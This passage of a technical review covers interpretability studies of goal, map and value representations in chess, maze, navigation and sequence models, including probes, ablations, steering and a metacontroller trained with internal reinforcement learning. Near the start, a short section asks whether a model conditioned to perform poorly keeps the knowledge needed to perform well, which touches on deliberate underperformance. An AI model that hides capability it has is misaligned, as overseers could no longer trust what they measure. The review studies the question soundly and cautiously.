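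Litman tested forks that attack the king and queen together, keeping only positions where the fork was the model's first choice at every rating. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. It also increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders, even though the model became less likely to play them, so greater confidence in good moves doesn't explain the whole shift. One early head contributed about equally at all ratings, while deeper heads contributed more at higher ratings.

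In this model, the rating changes which attention heads matter, not only how the output layer uses a finished result. The model's knowledge of the board could still be stable across ratings, since early layers could detect a threat at every rating and later layers could make more use of it at high ones. But Litman didn't test whether the concepts remain readable at low ratings, and Maia-3 receives the rating differently from Maia-2.

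Ablation can also mislead researchers about what a head does. Litman, in *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, found that removing one head of Maia-3 stopped a knight fork from being the first choice in 62 of 100 positions, which suggested that the head detected forks. In *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, the same ablation barely affected forks by pawns but raised the logits of pointless knight moves. The head seems to grade knight moves in general, which tests on knight forks alone could not reveal. Both experiments used only high ratings.

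A model can also find a good move and not play it, even when it hasn't been told to play badly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself and has no rating input. They applied its output layers to the activations at intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen there. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

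The network's final choice was often a quiet, safe move instead of a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations away from concepts associated with safety, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This method locates a conflict inside the original network more directly than retraining an output layer does. It could also show whether, when the rating is low, Maia-2 favours the best move after its first layer but not after its second, although two layers provide few points at which to observe the change.

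### From ratings to requested returns

These experiments suggest that a decision transformer asked for a low return may keep the information it would need to earn a high one, but nobody seems to have shown this for return-conditioned agents. Jiao and colleagues tested only Maia-2, and they warn that their results don't establish the same mechanism in language models or show that weak answers are deliberate concealment.

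Models conditioned on ratings probably differ from those conditioned on returns. A rating describes how a person usually plays, while a low return from a single episode may reflect bad luck. Most failures in MemoryDT's training data came from an agent acting at high temperature, and conditioning the model on failure also makes its actions more erratic. Imitating that randomness requires less knowledge than imitating the typical mistakes of a 1200-rated player.

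The probe test would be easy to repeat on MemoryDT. A researcher could train a probe to read the instruction at the end of the hallway with a target return of 0.90, then apply it with a target of 0. Retraining the output layer would be less informative, because MemoryDT already tends to turn towards the wrong object at 0, and a linear layer could recover the correct turn by swapping left and right. A better subject for that test would be a decision transformer whose low-return training data came from agents that never saw the instruction. It could imitate their failures without using the instruction. If a retrained output layer still recovered the correct turn at a low target, the network must have kept the information even though the requested behaviour didn't require it.

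## Reading maps and learned values in models that navigate

The concepts that Jiao and colleagues decoded from Maia-2 are facts about a single chess position. An agent that navigates also needs information about places it can't reach in one move, such as which locations connect and where the goal is. Researchers have looked for this information in transformers that solve mazes, navigate Manhattan or search for rewards in unfamiliar surroundings. The input to these models either specifies the goal or contains rewards that reveal it, and none of them receives a requested return.

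### A maze as a line of text

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers on mazes written out as tokens. (The paper dates from December 2024, with a revision in March 2025.) The text lists the connections between neighbouring squares in random order, then gives the starting square, the target and the shortest path between them. Every square has its own token, so each connection takes four tokens, including a semicolon that separates it from the next:

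(1,2) ↔ (1,3) ;

The model predicts the path one square at a time. The training text contains only shortest paths, so the model learns by behaviour cloning from a perfect demonstrator.

The mazes have no loops, so each has exactly one solution. A loop-free maze that joins n squares has n − 1 connections, which also fixes the length of the text that lists them. At four tokens per connection, a 5 × 5 maze needs 24 × 4 = 96 tokens and a full 7 × 7 maze needs 48 × 4 = 192. Spies and colleagues trained models on 5 × 5 mazes and sparser 6 × 6 mazes placed within a 7 × 7 grid, so the models learned every square's token without ever seeing a full 7 × 7 maze.

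Stan and Terry were chosen from a large set of trained models as the best for each of two ways of encoding a token's position in the text. Stan adds a learned vector for each position. Terry uses rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens.

| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | learned vectors | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
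| Parameters | 19.2 million | 19.0 million |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| First-layer heads that gather connections | 3 of 8 | 4 of 4 |

Reaching the target is weak evidence that a model has a map. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) tested a model trained only on mazes without forks. On mazes with forks, the model's path ended at the target 94.5% of the time but avoided walls only 37.5% of the time.

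### Heads that gather each connection

In both of the later models, Spies and colleagues found first-layer heads that attend from each semicolon to the token one or three places back. Those two tokens represent the squares that the connection joins, so the heads copy both ends of the connection to the semicolon, where later layers can use them together.

Stan's heads divide this work according to whether a square is even or odd. A square is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise. Neighbouring squares always differ, so every connection joins an even square to an odd one. One head attends more to the even square and another to the odd one, while a third splits its attention more often and sometimes stands in for the odd-square head. For the connection above, the even-square head reads (1,3) and the odd-square head reads (1,2).

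Stan's weights show the same division. In the QK circuit of the even-square head, the semicolon's query matches the keys of even squares best, and the position vectors increase attention to tokens one or three places back. The OV circuits also write larger vectors for the squares that each head attends to most. But after position 100 in the text, Stan's heads attend instead to tokens five and seven places back, which belong to the previous connection. Terry's heads overlap more and seem to specialise loosely in different regions of the maze.

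### Recovering the connections a second way

Attention patterns suggest what the heads copy, but not how the model stores the result. Spies and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream just after the first layer, with four times as many features as the stream has dimensions. On average, about 21 features were active at once in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions did not change the models' behaviour.

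To find the feature for a particular connection, they first compared mazes with and without that connection. This often failed because adding a connection can also change the solution, which changes the features that represent the path. They got better results with decision trees, which classify an example by applying a series of tests to its features. For each connection, they trained a tree to predict from the features at a semicolon whether that connection had just been listed. Each tree's training set had 10,000 examples, half of them with the connection.

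In Terry, one feature identifies each connection almost perfectly. In Stan, the decision trees needed two features, one specific to the connection and one that all the semicolons share. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same result. Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan doesn't completely separate its map from the position vectors.

They then checked whether the heads produce these features. For each connection they computed what the heads should write at the semicolon:

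the sum over heads h and squares c of A_hc × W_h t_c

Here t_c is the embedding of square c, W_h is the OV matrix of head h, and A_hc is head h's attention to that square. In Stan, the result pointed in nearly the same direction as the connection's feature after they subtracted 0.6 times the shared semicolon feature. They chose 0.6 because it gave the best match, so the agreement comes partly from fitting.

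Head patching doesn't need this adjustment. Spies and colleagues replaced one head's output at a semicolon with its average over 500 examples that lacked the connection, then measured how much the connection's feature changed. In Stan, patching the head for even squares and the heads for odd squares affected the features in the pattern expected from their attention. In Terry, patching also changed the features, but the effects weren't clearly divided between heads. The published effects are percentages of each head's own largest effect, so they show where each head has the most effect but can't be used to compare the sizes of different heads' effects.

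Nobody has traced a comparable path in MemoryDT, where Bloom and Bailey found a feature for the instruction but not the heads that carry it. The maze result explains how the map gets into the network, but not how the later layers search it for a route.

### Switching connections on and off

Spies and colleagues tested whether the models use the map by editing it and checking whether the predicted path fit the edited maze. They ran 200 examples for each connection and counted only mazes that the model had solved before the edit.

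A missing connection has no semicolon of its own in the text, so to add one, Spies and colleagues switched on its feature at every semicolon. In one example, they added a connection between (1,2) and (1,3), where the maze had a wall, and Terry's path changed to go through it. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. They suggest that the models may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

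The evidence for this asymmetry comes from Terry alone. Removing a connection from the solution of a loop-free maze would leave no route to the target, so the removal tests used mazes with an extra connection. This made the text describing each maze longer than any Stan had learned to handle. Stan failed on these mazes regardless of the edit, so its failed removals are not evidence of how it uses the features.

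Terry's result could also have a simpler explanation. Zeroing a feature at the semicolon leaves the two square tokens in the text, and later layers may recover the connection from them. An added feature appears at every semicolon, so the signal is repeated dozens of times. A fairer comparison would also remove the information from the square tokens.

Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases in Stan, even though Stan can't handle the same extra connection when it appears in the text. So its later layers can use a larger map than its position vectors let it read from the text. A researcher who tested only Stan's answers to longer mazes would have concluded that it couldn't reason about them at all.

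### Why edits based on linear probes failed

Ivanitskiy and colleagues had already decoded mazes from a transformer in 2023. They trained a linear probe for each side of each square, and the probes could reconstruct almost the whole maze from a single token, the marker that opens the path. However, attempts to change a model's route by editing along probe directions failed.

Spies and colleagues attribute this to the kind of two-part code they found in Stan. The earlier models also used learned position vectors. If such a model represents a connection with a specific feature and a shared one, a probe finds a single direction that mixes them, and editing along that direction also disturbs the shared feature.

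The location of the edit may matter too. Changing the map at the path marker leaves the semicolons unchanged, so tokens later in the path can still read the original connections from them. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers write a model of the world while also using it. Reading one layer may be enough to find this model, but controlling it may require editing several.

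Probes can also fail because the researcher has guessed wrong about how the model represents information. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes an eight-layer transformer trained on Sudoku solutions. The network organises its information by row, column and box because the rules apply to those units, whereas a person would probably look for the contents of each cell. Researchers can start with a sparse autoencoder without making this guess, but they still have to choose labels for the decision trees that sort the features.

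### From a map to a direction of travel

An agent that has a map of the possible moves must still choose among them. The clearest evidence about this choice comes from TaxiGPT, the street-navigation model in *World Modeling in Transformers* whose position features were described earlier as easy to edit. TaxiGPT receives a starting point, a destination and the turns taken so far. It learned from random walks between 4,516 intersections in Manhattan.

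The researchers sorted rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination, averaged the activations in each group, and found a plane in which the angle corresponds to that direction. They call this plane a goal compass. Setting the angle by hand made the model travel in the chosen direction for up to 12 moves, with a median error of 18.1°. Removing the compass cut the share of long trips (18 to 32 moves) that reached the destination from 94% to 23%, while removing a random plane left it at 94%. Even without the compass, at least 99.5% of the moves were still legal, so the map and the compass have separate functions.

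The model also has a feature that detects arrival. The researchers found it by changing only the destination of a ride, so that the taxi was either at its goal or far from it. When they added the feature while the taxi was far from its goal, the model's most probable action became stopping in 98.3% of cases.

Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. Subtracting it shortened the average successful trip from 3.72 to 1.26 times the length of the shortest route, but the share of trips that ended at the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. A requested return could plausibly act through a similar direction in an agent rewarded for speed, but nobody seems to have looked for one in a decision transformer.

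TaxiGPT made illegal turns mostly because it lost track of its location, even though its map was good. When the new study strengthened the feature for the correct intersection after every move, the share of long trips with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Earlier researchers had concluded from the model's mistakes that it had no coherent map.

The map depended heavily on the training records. In a network trained on nearly shortest routes, only 17.1% of intersections could be decoded with 90% accuracy, compared with 99.6% in the same-sized network trained on random walks. The first network still had a working compass. If this applies to decision transformers, training only on records of expert play may produce an agent that represents which way to go but has a poor map.

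### Learning an unfamiliar maze from rewards

In all the examples so far, the input specifies the destination. In-context reinforcement learning requires a model to infer the destination from steps and rewards recorded in its input, without any change to its weights. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) studies how a three-layer transformer does this.

The model's input is a series of steps from a random walk, followed by a query containing the agent's current state. Each step is one memory token that combines the state, action, next state and reward. In training, the model learned to output the best action for the query, whereas a decision transformer learns to predict the demonstrator's action. Each state is a list of ten random numbers, generated anew for every task, so the model can't recognise a place from training.

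Fang and Rajan used two families of tasks: a 5 × 5 grid with a reward on an unknown square, and a tree-shaped maze where each junction leads to two more and the reward is at the end of one branch. On the grid, the model played almost perfectly after finding the reward once. When it had seen only a roundabout route, it took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance.

They first tested whether the model works like a value-based method. The value of a state that is d moves from the reward is

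V = γ^d

with γ below 1. On the grid, linear decoders could read this value from the query token. But they did even better when d was the straight-line distance, which a diagonal makes shorter than the number of moves. Suppose one state is four squares to the left of the reward, and another is two squares left and two down. Both are four moves away, so with γ = 0.8 both have a value of 0.41. By straight-line distance, the second state is only 2.83 away and gets 0.53. The model's activations fit the straight-line figures better, so Fang and Rajan conclude that it represents geometry instead of the value of its actions. In the tree maze, decoders could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, too few to guide the agent from most places.

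They then looked for planning, which they took to mean retrieving the steps between the current state and the goal. They blocked the query token from attending to any memory of a chosen state along the route. Blocking the states in the middle made no difference in any of the three layers. The model needs information about its surroundings and the goal, but the query doesn't need to read the route between them.

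Fang and Rajan's explanation is that much of the computation happens in advance, at the memory tokens. On the grid, these tokens combine neighbouring steps into a layout, until each state's position and angle to the goal can be decoded from them. By the second layer, the query token also contains the angle to the goal, and the model moves in that direction. This resembles TaxiGPT's compass, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from decoders and blocked attention, not from setting the angle by hand.

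The model uses a different strategy in the tree maze. Only 6 of the 127 states require a turn into a left or right branch, those on the path from the root to the reward. At every other state except the reward, the best move is back towards the root. The model tags memory tokens on the path to the reward, starting mainly near the reward. At the last layer, the query attends to tagged memories of the current state and reads the turn from them. If there are none, the model goes back towards the root.

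To test this, Fang and Rajan allowed the query in the last layer to attend only to memories of the current state. The model's choices on the path stayed the same, including when they allowed only the memories on the path to the reward. When they allowed only memories off that path, the choices got worse.

Fang and Rajan describe this strategy as neither model-free nor model-based, the two standard kinds of reinforcement learning. Whether that is right depends on how the two terms are defined. The model doesn't trace a route when it receives the query, but it has already joined recorded steps into a route, which could count as planning ahead of time. Because the memory tokens can't access the query, the stored results have to work for any starting state.

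### Features in Llama that resemble learning signals

A study of a language model reached a different result. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found features in Llama 3 70B that resemble action values and the errors that a value-based method learns from. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) − Q(s, a)

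where s′ is the new situation and Q is the estimated value of an action. It is the same kind of error as the one actor-critic training uses, but for actions.

In the first task, Llama chooses left or right to reach one of two states, then chooses again to earn points. The first choice always earns 0. If Q for that choice is 4 and the best action in the next state has a value of 9, then with γ = 0.99 the error is 0 + 8.91 − 4 = 4.91, which raises Q for the first choice. A learner that counted only immediate rewards would never learn which first choice is better.

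Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes and often found the best policy. Q-learning, a standard value-based method, predicted its choices better than a version that counted only immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers. A feature in layer 34 had the highest correlation with the temporal-difference error, at 0.58. Setting this feature to zero made Llama play worse. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation in that layer did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning's.

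With a correlation of 0.58, the error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation, and this was the best match among many candidates. As with the random features in Maia-2, the control feature may have been mostly inactive. In a replication, two other language models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had features with similar correlations but did worse at the task, so such features don't guarantee that a model can learn from rewards.

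In a second task, Llama read the moves of a Q-learning agent on a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the next one. Removing four features that correlated with the error made its predictions worse, while removing control features made little difference. The values Llama represents may be estimates of the agent's values rather than its own evaluations, since such estimates would help it predict the agent's moves. The same ambiguity exists in a decision transformer trained on records from a value-based agent.

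Demircan and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for the grid results, that Llama copies the moves from the best earlier episode. On a 7 × 7 grid with random starting points, where such copying does no better than chance, Llama still learned to predict the moves. The researchers did not identify a circuit that computes the errors, and they name this as an open problem.

### Why the results differ

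The two studies examined different models with different tests, so their results don't contradict each other. Fang and Rajan looked for the final value of a state under the best policy, while Demircan and colleagues looked for estimates and errors that change as an agent learns.

| | Fang and Rajan | Demircan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 layers | 80 layers |
| Training | best actions in similar mazes | general text |
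| Input | one exploratory walk | many episodes |
| Evidence for a mechanism | decoders, blocked attention | correlations, removed features |

Differences in training probably explain much of the contrast. Fang and Rajan's model saw the same grid layout in every training task, so it could learn the geometry in advance and needed only to locate the reward. Llama's training on general text gave it no such preparation for a particular task, so a method that gradually updates its estimates over many episodes suits it better.

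Depth may also matter. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention can carry out temporal-difference updates in a single forward pass, one per layer. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends the theory to the softmax attention that ordinary transformers use. If value estimates start at zero, each simple update moves reward information about one step further back, so three layers could move it about three steps. Some routes in the tree maze take twelve. An 80-layer model has room for far more updates, though the proofs don't show that Llama performs them.

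These studies suggest that, besides the return-to-go, a decision transformer may have separate features for the map, its own position and the direction of the goal. The requested return could affect any of them. A researcher could test this by changing only the return while keeping the maze, the goal and the history fixed. If the map and position features stayed the same but the direction or the amount of wandering changed, the return would be affecting how the agent uses its map. This test is easier when the input names the goal than when the agent has to infer its own subgoals.

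## Finding goals the model was never told and switching between them

A model trained on records that don't name the demonstrator's goal has to infer it from the demonstrator's moves. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues looked for such inferred goals in sequence models they trained at Google (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025). The models learned from records of agents visiting coloured squares in a set order, with no rewards or goal labels. The researchers decoded the current goal from the models' activations, trained small controllers to change it, and then built a second network that discovers the goals and switches between them.

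### Two tasks with hidden subgoals

In the gridworld version, the agent moves in four directions on a 7 × 7 grid with four walls and eight squares of different colours, placed at random in each episode. A task is an ordered list of colours. The episode ends when the agent completes the list, steps on a coloured square out of order, or runs out of its 100 steps. The demonstrators follow shortest routes.

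The colours, numbered 0 to 7, come in fixed pairs, and each pair counts as one subgoal. The training data contain 16 tasks with three subgoals each. The test task has six subgoals (0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1 and 2-3), and none of the transitions between them occurs in the training tasks.

| Subgoal just completed | Next subgoal in training | Next subgoal in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 4-5 or 6-7 | 2-3 |
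| 2-3 | 0-1 or 6-7 | 4-5 |
| 4-5 | 0-1 or 2-3 | 6-7 |
| 6-7 | 2-3 or 4-5 | 0-1 |

The other version uses a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, on a 4 × 4 grid with one wall and four colours, each of which is a subgoal. The robot visits three colours in the training tasks and all four in the test, which again uses only transitions missing from training. The demonstrator was a PPO agent that received the direction of the shortest route as an extra input.

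Kobayashi and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer for the gridworld and used an eight-layer state-space model for the robot. A state-space model is a recurrent network that carries a running state from step to step instead of attending to earlier tokens. Both models have a residual stream of width 256.

### The training loss

At each step, the loss is

−ln p(a_t | o_1, ..., o_t) − λ ln p(o_(t+1) | o_1, ..., o_t)

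The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning. The second, weighted by λ, trains the model to predict the next observation. If the model gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5 and the next observation a probability of 0.4, then with λ = 0.01 the loss is 0.69 + 0.01 × 0.92 = 0.70. Kobayashi and colleagues list λ values of 0 and 0.01 for the gridworld and used 10 for the robot.

To find out what the second term contributes, they varied λ in the gridworld and measured how well they could steer the model towards subgoals. Some weight on the observations helped. With very low values of λ, they could not steer some models at all, although the researchers suspect this is specific to their environment.

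A possible reason is that the model predicts the next observation without receiving the action. In the gridworld, only the agent's position changes between observations, so predicting the next observation also requires working out where the demonstrator is heading. Chen and colleagues found that predicting observations did not improve their decision transformer's scores, but they did not measure how easily they could steer it.

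Longer training and moderate weight decay also made the models easier to steer. Adding random moves to the demonstrations made little difference.

### Reading the current subgoal

Each move is evidence about the demonstrator's subgoal g. By Bayes' rule,

P(g | moves so far) is proportional to P(g) × the product over steps k of P(a_k | o_k, g)

Suppose a demonstrator is equally likely to be heading for a red square straight to its right or a blue one far to the right and above. It always moves right if its subgoal is red, and half the time if its subgoal is blue. After one, two and three moves to the right, the probability that it is heading for red is 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89. A perfect predictor of the next move would use these probabilities to weight the moves expected under each subgoal.

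Kobayashi and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of the gridworld model to predict the current subgoal from the residual stream at a single step. The probes put more probability on the correct subgoal later in the episode. Accuracy also increased with depth, from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, averaged over ten models. In the main text, they describe the subgoal as most readable close to the final layer, but in the appendix they report that accuracy falls again near the output in models trained for more than 100,000 steps.

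An accuracy of 50% is lower than it looks, because the colours come in pairs. An observer who remembered only the last coloured square would know the subgoal for certain between the two squares of a pair. On the way to a new pair, the observer would have to guess among four subgoals at the start of the episode and between two later on. If all six legs of a training task took equally long, this observer would be right

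(0.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 6 = 71%

of the time, without considering which way the demonstrator was moving. Kobayashi and colleagues don't report a baseline of this kind. The probes are good evidence that the model represents something about the subgoal, but they don't recover everything that a good observer would know. The rest may be missing from the activations or stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

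A nonlinear probe might recover more, but it might also compute the subgoal itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests for this problem by decoding a navigating agent's upcoming moves with decoders of different sizes. If the decoder were doing the navigation, a four-layer decoder should have consistently beaten a two-layer one, but it did not.

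### One matrix per subgoal

To change the subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a controller between two layers of the model. At every time step, it replaces the residual stream e with

e + U e

where U is a 256 × 256 matrix. They trained one matrix for each subgoal and kept the model's own weights fixed. The training adjusted U to make the recorded actions more probable whenever that subgoal was the current one, so it required subgoal labels. In the gridworld, they limited each matrix to rank 16, which means it is the product of a 256 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 256 matrix and has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536.

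The skill vectors that Karvonen added to chess models push the activations the same way in every situation, whereas the push from U depends on e. Suppose one entry of e is 1 when the red square is to the right and −1 when it is to the left, and the later layers use another entry to choose between moving right and left. U can add four times the first entry to the second, which adds 4 when the square is to the right and −4 when it is to the left. A fixed vector could add only one of these values, so it would send the agent the wrong way half the time.

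The researchers then ran the test tasks, switching on the controllers in the right order. Averaged over five seeds, success rates were high in both environments when the controller was near the middle of the network. Without controllers, the models complete such sequences by chance only about once in a million episodes.

The correct subgoal labels determined when each controller was active, so the model didn't have to remember the order of the colours. It still had to find a route to each square while avoiding the walls and the other colours. It had to do this after transitions that never occurred in training, and in episodes longer than any it had trained on.

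### Why control works best in the middle

The probes could read the subgoal from the middle layers onwards, but controllers worked less well in the later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the model needs several layers to turn a subgoal into an action. The subgoal can remain readable in the residual stream after the model has finished using it, but if a controller changes it that late, few layers remain to act on the change. A controller placed very early probably acts before the model has computed the facts about the layout that the controller needs.

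*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenVLA, a robot model that receives camera images and a written instruction. The researchers could read the goal at the last of the model's 32 layers. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction tokens at layer 8 made the robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 runs, but fixed vectors and one-off patches at layers 12 to 20 never did so in 158 runs.

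Part of the reason is specific to OpenVLA, which produces each movement as a series of action tokens. After a one-off patch, the later action tokens can still attend to the original instruction. When Srivastava and Aqlan patched every action token at layer 24, they redirected 15 of 18 runs. This can't explain why Kobayashi and colleagues' late controllers did worse, because they applied their controllers at every step and their models received no instruction.

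The parts of a network that represent a property most clearly may also not be those that use it. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the attention heads in language models that most strongly represent a time horizon are almost entirely different from those that control it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without regularisation favour directions that give misleading results when researchers edit along them. The subgoal probes were trained without weight decay, so this warning may apply to them. It doesn't apply to the controllers, which the researchers trained on the model's actions rather than the probes' readings.

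### Discovering the controllers without labels

Most recorded behaviour has no subgoal labels, so Kobayashi and colleagues built a metacontroller, a second network that reads the frozen model's mid-depth activations and generates a matrix U_t for every step.

During training, part of the metacontroller reads the whole episode, including steps that have not happened yet, and condenses it into 32 numbers. From this summary, the current activations and a memory of earlier ones, an encoder produces the mean μ_t and variance Σ_t of a normal distribution. The network draws a proposed code z̃_t of eight numbers from this distribution. A switch β_t between 0 and 1, which depends only on the present and the past, then determines how much of the proposal to accept:

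z_t = β_t × z̃_t + (1 − β_t) × z_(t−1)

When β_t is 0, the old code stays, and when β_t is 1, the proposal replaces it. A decoder then turns z_t into the matrix U_t.

The loss at each step is

−ln p(a_t | o_1, ..., o_t, z_1, ..., z_t) + α × KL(N(μ_t, Σ_t) ‖ N(0, I))

Access to the future would let the metacontroller simply encode every upcoming action. The second term makes this expensive. It measures how far the proposal's distribution is from a standard normal, which contains no information about the episode. For one number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

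½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is 0 for μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2.3 for μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. When the switch is at 0, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can use the standard normal at no cost. The metacontroller therefore does best with codes that it can specify once and keep for many steps, and a subgoal is a natural candidate.

After training, the switch stayed close to 0 most of the time and rose to about 1 when the demonstrator changed subgoals, although no term in the loss directly penalises frequent switching. Kobayashi and colleagues call the segmentation essentially perfect and illustrate it with three episodes from each environment.

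The result depends on α and on clean data. The researchers tried seven values of α and chose the settings that later gave the best reinforcement learning results. Training the metacontroller required no subgoal labels, but tuning it used rewards from the test task. They tuned the competing methods in the same way. The metacontroller discovered subgoals less well from noisy demonstrations, so they removed the random variation from the robot demonstrator's actions.

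Freezing the sequence model was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained it together with the metacontroller, most values of α led to a single switch at the start of the episode. One possible reason is that using a single code for the whole task makes the KL term smaller. Specifying one of 16 training tasks adds at least ln 16 = 2.8 to the term, while specifying one of four subgoals three times adds 3 × ln 4 = 4.2. A model whose weights can still change can learn to carry out a whole task from one code, but such codes can't be recombined to put the subgoals in a new order. Freezing the model prevents it from learning whole tasks this way, so the metacontroller has to use what the model can already do.

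The researchers also tested whether a code has the same effect in other situations. They let the robot act under random codes, recorded which code was active when it reached a given colour, and used that code in other layouts. Switching to it at step 30 raised the rate of reaching the colour from 23% to 36%. For the transition from colour 0 to colour 1, which never occurs in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes transfer between situations, but reusing one fails most of the time.

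### Reinforcement learning on the controllers

The test task gives a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 for everything else. Ordinary reinforcement learning would try slightly different actions at each step and strengthen the ones that led to a reward. The algorithm here scores each episode against the rest of its batch:

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R + a small constant)

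If every episode in a batch fails, A is 0 for all of them and the model learns nothing. When only one episode in a million succeeds, a training run of a million episodes would contain about one success.

Kobayashi and colleagues instead applied reinforcement learning to the codes, a method they call internal reinforcement learning. They replaced the encoder, which requires information from the future, with a policy that chooses a code based on past and present activations. They kept the sequence model, the switch and the decoder fixed. The policy chooses a code, the sequence model acts under it until the switch's value rises above a threshold, and then the policy chooses again.

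In the gridworld, this reduces up to 100 choices per episode to about six. If each code selected one of the four subgoals at random and always worked, the right sequence would occur on average once in 4⁶ = 4,096 episodes. With batches of 1,024 episodes, about one batch in five would contain a success.

Having fewer choices also makes it easier to learn from a success. When the policy chooses individual actions, the estimated gradient contains a noisy term for each one, and its variance grows with the length of the episode. Choosing codes instead reduces this to one noisy term per code. Kobayashi and colleagues derive this for a simplified case with a single code and one final reward. They note that the noise then grows with the number of dimensions in the code, so the method depends on first finding a compact set of codes.

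They compared five methods over up to a million episodes.

| Method | What the policy chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | a code, kept until the switch opens | high success rate |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | every action | failed to learn |
| Switch always open | a new code at every step | higher initial success, but failed to learn |
| Sequence model trained with the metacontroller | a code | stayed near zero |
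| CompILE, an earlier method for finding subtasks | a code inferred from observations | stayed near zero |

Each method had 30 runs, and the paper plots the median and the middle half of the results. For the robot, success rates are relative to the demonstrator, which completed the test task 70% of the time, so a plotted value of 100% would mean success in 70% of episodes.

The version with the always-open switch was also better than ordinary reinforcement learning at finding successes early on, but it could not build on them, so keeping each code for many steps seems to matter for learning as well as for exploration. The tasks suit the method unusually well, though, because the researchers made them from a few reusable subgoals. They tested one new sequence in each environment and caution that their setup was highly controlled.

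Independent replication has only begun. According to Ecosyste.ms' *metacontroller* page, a programmer using the name lucidrains created an open-source version on 27 December 2025. On the project's PyPI page, the developers credit Diego Calanzone with reproducing the interpretable segmentation in BabyAI, another set of gridworld tasks. They give no figures or reinforcement learning results, and they describe their version of the coloured-square task as ongoing. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the full method or a detailed criticism of it.

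### A belief, a handle or a goal

The probes support the modest claim that the model's activations contain information about the subgoal a demonstrator is pursuing. The researchers applied the probes to demonstrators' episodes, in which the model predicts moves but doesn't choose them.

When the model acts, its own moves become evidence about the "demonstrator's" goal. In the example with the red and blue squares, a perfect predictor first moves right with a probability of 0.75. If it does, the probability that the demonstrator is heading for red rises to 0.67, and the probability of another move right to 0.83. The model can end up walking steadily to red even though it started with no preference. Its belief about the demonstrator's goal would then work much like a goal of its own. To test this, a researcher could apply the probes to episodes the model generates and check whether the early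 readings predict where it goes.

The controllers reliably change the behaviour by changing the activations. But the researchers trained the controllers on further demonstrations, so some of the skill may be in the matrices. A matrix could read the direction of the red square and add a signal that favours moving that way, bypassing whatever circuit the model normally uses to pursue a subgoal.

Two findings suggest that the controllers don't bypass the model completely. They did worse in late layers, where writing a preference for an action should be easiest. They also failed in some models trained with a very low λ, so they depend on what the sequence model has learned. But neither finding identifies the normal circuit. A simple test would be to switch on the controller for red and check whether a probe in a later layer then predicts "red". Activation patching would avoid trained controllers.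 A researcher could copy the mid-depth activations from an episode where the demonstrator is heading for red into one with the same layout where the demonstrator is heading for blue. The edits to maze connections in Spies and colleagues' transformers are better evidence about the normal circuit, because the edited features came from the models' activations on ordinary mazes.

A component can also be enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found 122 attention heads in a 64-layer coding model that carry the next subtask of a program. When they blocked the other heads in the upper layers from reading the description of that subtask, the model still usually wrote the right code. Performance also stayed largely intact when they blocked the 122 heads instead, and it fell sharply only when they blocked 250.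 Kobayashi and colleagues report no comparable experiment that removes the subgoal information to test what the model can no longer do.

Whether a model has a goal of its own depends on the definition. For Sen Sharma and colleagues, a goal must be an internal state that forms before the action begins, allows different ways of reaching the same result, and lasts until the action is complete. The table applies these criteria to their coding model and to the coloured-square models.

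| Criterion | Coding model | Coloured-square models |
|---|---|---|
| Forms before the action | readable in over 90% of cases three tokens before the code starts | untested when the model acts by itself |
| Allows different means | copying it into a program in another language triggers the same operation in up to 96% of cases | controllers work in new layouts and new orders |
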